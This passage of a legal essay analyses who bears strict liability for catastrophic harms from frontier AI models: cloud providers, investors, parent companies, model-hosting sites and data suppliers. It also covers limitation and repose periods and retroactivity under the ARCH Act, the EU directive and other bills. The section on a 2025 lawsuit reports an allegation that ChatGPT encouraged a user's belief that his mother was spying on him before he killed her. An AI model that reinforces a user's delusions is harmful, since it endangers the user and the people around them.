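P can see how many chips D uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, so it can roughly estimate the size of the run. If 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the ARCH Act's threshold. But P can't tell whether D is training M on virology or customer service. To find out, P would have to read D's data or test M, but its contract with D may forbid this and encryption may prevent it.

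A cloud provider can stop an AI model only by crude means, such as switching off the machines it runs on. That cuts off all the model's customers at once, including any hospital that relies on it. The provider usually can't correct a single answer or suspend a single customer. If the company running the model rents from several providers, it can move its work to another one.

Some cloud providers do much more than this. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own platform. In a 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft wrote that it filtered harmful content across that service and had turned on a safety filter by default for the Llama 2 models it hosted. A provider that sells access to a model and filters its answers looks much more like a deployer than a company that only rents out computing power. Under a public deployment rule, it could be carrying on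 the covered activity itself, even though another company trained the model.

### Supplying the activity or carrying it on

Both Restatements impose strict liability on whoever "carries on" the dangerous activity. A company that rents a drill or sells diesel to a blaster does not carry on blasting. If the blast damages a house, the homeowner can recover from the supplier only by showing that the supplier was careless or supplied something defective.

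Knowing that some customers are dangerous does not normally change this. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, which had offered the group the same services as everyone else. The claim was for aiding terrorism, not for strict liability, but P could make a similar argument if a terrorist used M on P's machines.

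The law treats people who hire a contractor for dangerous work differently from people who supply one, though by default the hirer is still not liable for what the contractor does. *Kelli Brandenburg v. Robert Luethi*, a Wisconsin case about a contractor whose herbicide allegedly damaged the neighbours' trees, restates that rule along with an exception for inherently dangerous work. Private Law Theory's *The Distinction Between a Principal’s Liability for Torts of an Independent Contractor* (2024) gives the example of a parking authority in Paterson, New Jersey, that hired a firm to demolish a building. The firm's wrecking ball knocked part of a wall onto the roof next door. Under this exception, the hirer is generally liable only if the contractor was careless.

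Section 427A of the Second Restatement covers people who hire a contractor for work that they know, or have reason to know, involves an abnormally dangerous activity. They are liable for physical harm to the same extent as the contractor, even if neither was careless.

Suppose D pays P to run the training, and P's engineers load D's data, start the run, restart it after crashes and hand over the finished weights. P is then the contractor and D is the hirer. If training is abnormally dangerous, a court could find that P carries it on, just as a blasting firm carries on the blasting it does for a landowner. D would also be liable under section 427A, even though it outsourced the work.

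If D's engineers start and supervise the run on rented machines, D carries on the activity and P is closer to the firm that rented out the drill. Section 427A would not help the victims sue P, because it makes those who hire contractors liable for the contractors, not the reverse. Many arrangements fall between these two, with P's staff tuning the network or fixing faults while D's staff make decisions about M. A sensible test would be who decides what the run trains and whether it continues. P's power to cut off a customer who doesn't pay should not be enough, since every landlord has a similar power.

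P could also be strictly liable under section 427A as the hirer if it paid D to build a model for P's own products, even though D did all the training. P would reply that it had bought shares and a licence and had not commissioned work. It could be hard to tell whether P had commissioned work when one deal combines investment, computing and rights to use the resulting models. Ramakrishnan notes that several leading developers have close partnerships with cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

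### The ARCH Act's infrastructure exemption

The Future of Life Institute's model bill exempts suppliers of computing, cloud hosting, networking, storage and "similar generally-available infrastructure", but only if they do not "direct or materially shape" the model's design, training, fine-tuning, evaluation or release.

The bill does not define "materially shape". If D designed M to run efficiently on P's chips, P has had some influence on the design. P would probably keep the exemption, because the chips affect the cost and speed of training far more than they affect what M learns. A supercomputer that P built to D's specifications would be hard to call "generally available", but the drafters probably did not mean to make P liable for the layout of a building.

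Even without the exemption, P would be liable only if it were also a frontier developer, which normally means having conducted or directed a large training run. A provider that helped decide when to release M, but had never trained a large model or managed a company that had, would not be liable. The limit on the exemption matters more for a company like Google, which trains its own models and also supplies computing to Anthropic. Google could be liable for a catastrophe that Claude caused if it had done enough to shape Claude, but not merely for renting out the chips.

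### The claim that Microsoft approved GPT-4o

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how a partner might shape a release. First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and some unnamed employees and investors (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). In August 2025, Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him.

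The bank alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", and profited from the model (complaint quoted in Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge that the roughly two dozen lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT could soon become 50 or more (Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

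Some public evidence indicates that Microsoft had a role in OpenAI's releases. In its 2023 submission, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose procedures the two companies had set up in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. In its report on GPT-4o, OpenAI thanked Microsoft's safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Neither document proves that Microsoft approved GPT-4o through the board or knew of any shortened tests.

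The bank is suing for negligence and a defective product, and one killing is far below the ARCH Act's definition of catastrophe. If the same conduct had led to a hundred deaths in a year, Microsoft might argue that it had not materially shaped the release. That would be hard to argue if the board could block releases, and easier if the board only gave advice. In either case, the victims would still have to show that Microsoft was a frontier developer. They might say that Microsoft "conducted" OpenAI's training runs by operating the supercomputers, and Microsoft would answer that OpenAI conducted them and Microsoft supplied the machines.

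The exemption also discourages providers from examining their customers' models. A company that trains its own large models and rents machines to D would be safer under the bill if it never looked at M. If it tested M and persuaded D to delay the release, it would have shaped both the evaluation and the release, so it could lose the exemption. A legislature could avoid this by stating that a provider does not lose the exemption by testing a model, warning its developer or refusing to host it.

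### Investors and parent companies

Investors are less directly involved in the activity than P. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does. The ARCH Act keeps that rule for passive investors and lenders, and for individual board members who do not manage the developer's work.

An investor can influence a developer without managing it. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board when GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and gave it up that July (Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024)). An observer attends meetings but has no vote, so the seat is weak evidence of control. The safety board is stronger evidence, because it dealt with the releases themselves. But even a veto over occasional releases might not amount to the "day-to-day managerial authority" that the bill requires.

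The same phrase could protect a parent company that makes only the largest decisions. The complaint in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) describes the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as the parent that governs the whole organisation and sets its safety mission. A parent like this that set the policy and left its subsidiary to carry it out could argue that it had no day-to-day role.

Pollution law uses a different test. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan. The US Supreme Court held that owning and supervising the subsidiary did not make the parent an operator of the plant. The parent would be an operator only if it had itself managed or directed the operations that caused the pollution. Under that test, a parent that overruled its subsidiary's safety staff and ordered the release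 of a model could be liable for that one decision. This seems a better test for AI than daily management, since a company may decide to release a dangerous model in a single meeting.

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more radical rule in 1991. If a company could not pay a tort judgment, its shareholders would owe the unpaid amount in proportion to their shares. If D left $6 billion unpaid, someone with 2% of its shares would owe $120 million. This would give investors a reason to ask about safety before buying shares, but a pension fund with a small holding knows even less about M than P does.

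### Sites that host model files and companies that sell data

Under a release rule, D is the obvious publisher, but a site such as Hugging Face also makes M available by sending copies to anyone who asks. If that counted as release, the site could be strictly liable for more than a million models, most of which it has never tested.

The ARCH Act exempts businesses that host a model or distribute it on substantially the same terms as they received it. Without such an exemption, a site would probably rely on section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which does not treat websites as the publisher of information that someone else provides. A court would have to decide whether model weights are "information" under section 230, and whether the claim treats the site as the publisher of the weights.

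Once a site knows that it hosts the hobbyist's version of M with no safeguards, it can remove the file, which stops new downloads from that page. That supports holding a site liable for negligence if it ignores a clear warning, more than it supports strict liability for every upload.

Data suppliers range from a newspaper whose articles D copied without asking to a firm that D pays to write hacking exercises. The newspaper has no reason to know about M, but the firm is helping to create a dangerous skill. The ARCH Act exempts suppliers of datasets and tools unless they direct or materially shape the model's development. The firm might not qualify for this exemption, but even then it would be liable only if it was also a frontier developer.

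### Should suppliers have to pay?

The best argument for making suppliers liable is that D may not be able to pay. Suppose M has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and D could pay only $4 billion. After such an accident, the victims would be $6 billion short. D would also take too little care. A precaution that cost $30 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $50 million in expected harm, but it would save D only $20 million in expected liability, so D would skip it.

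If P had to pay whatever D could not, the same precaution would save P $30 million a year. P and D could split the cost equally and both save money. P could also make the precaution a condition of renting its machines, and D would have few alternatives because only a handful of companies can supply enough chips. D would have even less choice if its contract tied it to one provider. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that ChatGPT users have sued Microsoft for allegedly forcing OpenAI to use only its cloud, although a federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim.

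This works only for precautions that P can check. P runs the network, so it can verify that D has capped the rate at which data leaves the machines. It can't easily verify that D removed virology from the training data or that D's staff respond to alerts. That would require access to D's code, data and perhaps its customers' conversations. Users such as patients and law firms have good reasons to object to that access. D does too, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models that compete with their cloud customers' models. A provider could also use its liability as an excuse to turn away a rival.

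Holding suppliers liable also duplicates costs. When D can pay in full, holding P liable too gives victims no more money, but P still has to buy insurance and hire lawyers. Limiting P's liability to what D can't pay would reduce this waste.

Nuclear law usually puts all the liability on the plant's operator and requires the operator to carry insurance or other financial security. The main international conventions exempt the companies that built the reactor. India departed from this model in 2010 by letting operators recover from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there for years afterwards. The ARCH Act also exempts suppliers but does not require developers to carry insurance. If D went bankrupt after a catastrophe, the victims would have neither an insurer nor P to recover from under the Act. Requiring D to carry insurance would largely solve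 this problem without making P inspect its customers' work.

A legislature could also give providers specific duties in place of strict liability. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the resources those customers were using. P can do both without reading D's data. If P failed to do so, and a proper shutdown would have prevented the harm, the victims could sue P for its own carelessness.

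## When the activity ends: continuing conduct, completed acts and time limits

D can quickly stop hosting M, but it can't undo the training run or recall weights that others have downloaded. If the covered activity is training or release, D's liability comes from an act that is soon over, whereas hosting, operating or storing M continues until D stops. The difference affects how long victims have to sue, whether a new statute applies to an old model, and whether D can end its exposure by withdrawing M.

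### Limitation, repose and continuing torts

A limitation period is the time a victim has to sue, and it often starts when the victim discovers the injury. A repose period also limits the time to sue, but it starts with the defendant's act, such as a sale, so it can run out before anyone has been hurt.

The leading American case on the difference is *CTS v. Waldburger* (2014). CTS had stored chemicals at an electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, and sold the site in 1987. Landowners there learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, and they sued in 2011. Their claims met the limitation period because they had only recently found out. But North Carolina also had a repose period, which barred claims brought more than ten years after the defendant's last act. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal law extending limitation periods for pollution victims had left the repose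 period in place. The landowners' claims had therefore expired in 1997, twelve years before they knew about the contamination. The Court added that judges can pause a limitation period, but not a repose period, for a diligent victim whom extraordinary circumstances kept from suing.

Under the continuing tort doctrine, the limitation period does not start until the wrongful conduct stops. In *Feltmeier v. Feltmeier* (2003), a leading case summarised by LexPlug, Illinois's highest court treated years of domestic abuse as one continuing tort, so the period started with the last injurious act. Continuing harm alone is not enough, because every element of the tort, including the conduct, must continue, as South Dakota's highest court explained in *Holland v. City of Geddes* (2000).

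When the harm comes from a single catastrophe, the limitation period normally can't start before the injury, so it matters little whether the defendant's conduct was continuing. That question matters much more for repose periods, which run from the defendant's last act.

### Lasting effects of a finished act

Pollution cases show how courts separate conduct from its effects. A waste company ran a city-owned landfill in Illinois from 1971 to 1974, and toxic waste leached into neighbouring land. The neighbours had known about the contamination for more than five years when they sued in 1991, but they argued that the damage was still going on. In *Powell v. City of Danville* (1993), the Appellate Court of Illinois held that the claim against the company was too late, because the wrongful act was the dumping, which had ended in 1974, and the company no longer controlled the site. The court contrasted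 the company with a city that kept discharging sewage into a stream and could have stopped.

The Colorado Supreme Court took a different view in *Hoery v. United States* (2003). The US government had disposed of toxic chemicals at an air force base in Denver until 1994, according to the Tenth Circuit (2003), and a homeowner seven blocks away sued in 1998. The Colorado court held that the tort was still continuing because the government's wrongful conduct included failing to remove the chemicals and stop them spreading.

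Published weights are closer to the Illinois landfill, since D has no control over downloaded copies. The Colorado reasoning makes most sense where the defendant could still clean up. Victims might try to use that reasoning if D had left M on its own download page, but a case about online defamation weighs against that argument.

In December 1996, a New York state agency posted a report online criticising an official named George Firth. He sued in March 1998, after the one-year limitation period had ended, and argued that each viewing was a new publication. In *Firth v. State of NY* (2002), the New York Court of Appeals disagreed, because otherwise the limitation period would never end for anything on a website. The court accepted that a new edition can restart the period, but held that adding unrelated material to the site does not. By analogy, a download of M in 2031 would not be a new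 release, but publishing an improved version would be, at least for harm from that version. A court might be less willing to protect the publisher of a dangerous model than the publisher of a report, since the judges in *Firth* were partly concerned with the free exchange of information.

Hosting looks more like a series of performances, because D's machines run M again for every answer. The Illinois Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply the single-publication rule to defamatory material that was screened several times, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Subject Index Statutes of Limitation and Repose*.

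### Published in 2027, used in an attack in 2032

Suppose D finishes training M in June 2025 and publishes the weights in January 2027. In February 2032, someone uses a downloaded copy in an attack that kills 150 people. Suppose also that each rule in the table was in force when D published M, that M was defective where the rule requires a defect, and that the victims' families learned of M's role at once.

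| Rule | Does it cover the deaths? | Last month to sue |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act, if only the open-weight clause applies | No | None |
| ARCH Act, if the general clause applies too | Yes | February 2038 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, if D published M commercially | February 2035 |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | February 2036 |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | Yes, unless a state repose period has ended | Depends on the state |

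The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act gives victims six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have. But the five-year period in its open-weight clause ends in January 2032, weeks before the attack, so the six years never begin. The families would have a claim only if the Act's general clause, which has no such limit, also applied to published models. The institute's summary suggests that it doesn't, since it describes liability for open weights as lasting "for five years after release".

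The cut-off is also unclear when deaths fall on both sides of it. If 60 people died in December 2031 and 50 in February 2032, the total would pass 100 within twelve months, but only the first 60 deaths would be within five years of release. The families of those 60 would argue that their losses fell within the five years, and D would reply that there was no catastrophe until February, when the total passed 100.

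The ARCH Act's time limit runs from discovery of the injury, even if nobody yet knows the cause. This is a problem for published weights because they are hard to trace. If investigators did not identify M until 2039, the families would be too late even under the general clause, unless a court paused the time limit. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, starts its four-year limit only when the victim should have discovered both the harm and its cause. Using the same wording in the ARCH Act would fix the problem.

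Under the European Union's directive, the three-year period starts when the victim knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A separate ten-year period runs from the date D placed M on the market and ends in January 2037. If the families identified M only in June 2034, their three years would run until June 2037, but they would have to sue by January 2037 because the ten-year period ends then. If a company substantially modified M and supplied its version commercially in 2030, a new ten-year period would start for that version.

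The directive allows 25 years when a latent personal injury kept the victim from suing within ten. The old directive had no such extension. A French woman who was vaccinated in 2003 and became ill in 2004 sued the manufacturer in 2020. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, argued that an unconditional ten-year cut-off for progressive injuries violated fundamental rights (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Liability for Vaccines*, 2025). The court upheld the cut-off in March 2026. It also held that the three-year period begins once the damage has definitively become apparent, even if the illness is still getting worse (Dilworth, *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*, 2026).

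The extension could help someone who develops cancer in 2040 from a chemical released in the 2032 attack. It would probably not help the family of someone killed instantly in an attack in February 2037. The directive refers to the latency of the injury, not to the ten years that M would have been available before it did any damage.

American state law could shorten the time further. The ARCH Act sets a limitation period but does not mention repose. In a state with a general repose statute like the one in the Asheville case, D could argue that the Act left that statute in place, as the federal pollution law had. Some cases would then depend on how the activity was defined. A ten-year repose period would end in June 2035 if it ran from the end of training and in January 2037 if it ran from publication. A family that sued in 2036 would therefore be too late under a training rule but in time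 under a release rule. A training rule covers more events than a release rule, but it starts the repose period earlier.

### The same attack through a hosted model

Suppose instead that D kept the weights, opened M to customers in January 2027 and updated it every month. The attacker used an ordinary account in February 2032. The ARCH Act's five-year limit would not apply, so the families could sue until February 2038. The dates under the AI LEAD Act and the EU directive would be the same as for published weights.

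Monthly updates would not normally restart the directive's ten-year period, because only a substantial modification does that and routine corrections are not substantial. If D was still hosting M in 2038 and had never substantially modified it, D could argue that the directive no longer covered new injuries. Victims might answer that years of updates had made M a new product. While D controls M, the directive makes D responsible for defects caused by its updates or by a lack of necessary safety updates. The directive thus treats hosting as continuing conduct when deciding whether M is defective, but counts the ten years from a single date.

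A hosting rule would favour the families under an American repose statute that counts from the last act. D's last relevant act would be running M for the attacker in February 2032, so a ten-year period would end in 2042. Under a training rule, the families would have to rely on the monthly updates, and D would reply that M was already dangerous in 2025. Courts may count from the act that caused the loss even if the defendant kept working afterwards. Hinshaw's *Illinois Appellate Court Holds Legal Malpractice Claim Is Barred* describes a repose period that ran from a lawyer's last negligent act in 2013, although the client pointed to bad advice in 2017.

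Under a hosting rule, D could also end its exposure to further liability by shutting M down and deleting the weights in March 2032, though it would still owe compensation for the attack. A publisher that took down its file on the same day would remain exposed to liability for harm from every copy already downloaded, until any cut-off applied.

### Should liability for published weights expire?

That difference is the best argument for a cut-off. Without one, an insurer covering a published model would have to price harm that might happen in 2045, and D could do nothing to end the risk. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so D would have to keep renewing its cover. With a five-year limit, D and its insurer would at least know when D's liability for new harm ends.

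A cut-off leaves more harm uncompensated when the danger fades slowly. Suppose M's expected harm is $10 million in the first year after publication.

| Annual fall in expected harm | Total expected harm | Harm after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million | $0.6 million (3%) |
| 20% | $50 million | $16 million (33%) |
| 5% | $200 million | $155 million (77%) |

Nobody knows which row is closest. Software companies may fix the flaws that M can exploit, and attackers may switch to newer models. But cheaper chips would let more people run M, and better fine-tuning methods could make it more capable than it was in 2027. Defences against a new pathogen may also take longer to develop than a software patch. A single five-year limit for every ability is therefore hard to justify.

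Another traditional reason for time limits is that evidence disappears. That reason carries less weight here, because a published model will run in 2045 just as it did in 2027, and the evidence of a recent attack is still fresh. Under strict liability, the victims also don't need old e-mails showing whether D was careful, though they may need old records to prove foreseeability under the ARCH Act's open-weight clause.

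Claims about a defect depend more heavily on old records. The six-year record-keeping rule in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let D delete its test results in January 2033, less than a year after the attack. Mondaq's *Product Liability Directive* advises manufacturers to consider the EU's 25-year limit when deciding how long to keep documents.

Legislatures can exempt lasting hazards from a cut-off. Barclay (2015) notes that North Carolina has since exempted groundwater contamination from the rule that defeated the landowners in Asheville. Like polluted groundwater, published weights can injure people long after the defendant's last act, and the victims may have had no earlier chance to sue. To keep D insurable, a legislature could cap D's total liability for old releases instead of ending it after five years.

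### Models older than the statute

Suppose a state passes the ARCH Act and it takes effect in July 2028, when M is eighteen months old. The bill specifies only an effective date, by default 90 days after enactment. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court wrote that such a date "does not even arguably suggest" that a law applies to earlier conduct. Courts presume that a statute does not attach new consequences to events completed before its enactment unless the legislature made clear that it should. The decision concerned a federal law, but state courts generally apply a similar presumption.

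If D published M in January 2027, the release was complete before the law existed, and D would probably not be strictly liable. The families could argue that the later attack is the event that matters. *Landgraf* would give them some support, since it says that a law is not retroactive merely because it is applied to a case arising from earlier conduct.

D's position is weaker if it is still hosting M. In *Fernandez-Vargas v. Gonzales* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a 1996 immigration law to a man who had re-entered the country illegally in 1982. The Court's reason was that he had chosen to stay after the law took effect. He had six months' warning in which to leave, and his re-entry was not "a past act that he is helpless to undo". D could similarly shut M down during the 90 days. The comparison isn't exact, because the man was breaking the law by staying, while D may lawfully host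 M. But D would also be choosing to continue under the new rule.

D could also argue in its defence that the ARCH Act's designation clause does not mention hosting, and that it had developed, trained and released M by July 2028. The families would reply that D still "maintains" M, a word in the bill's definition of a frontier developer, and that each monthly update is further development. D's defence would be strongest if it had not changed M since 2027. A statute that named hosting as a covered activity would avoid the dispute.

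The Institute's product liability bill expressly applies to harm after the effective date, "regardless of when" the developer built or released the model. If a state passed both this bill and the ARCH Act, D would argue that the drafters knew how to cover old models but chose not to in the ARCH Act. The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over harm that had already happened. The National Law Review lists this first among the bill's possible shortcomings.

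According to *Landgraf*, the constitutional obstacles to retroactive civil laws are now "modest", so legislatures have considerable freedom to pass them. Making D liable for old weights would compensate victims but could not change a decision D made in 2027. If D still hosts M, liability would also give D a reason to repair the model or shut it down.
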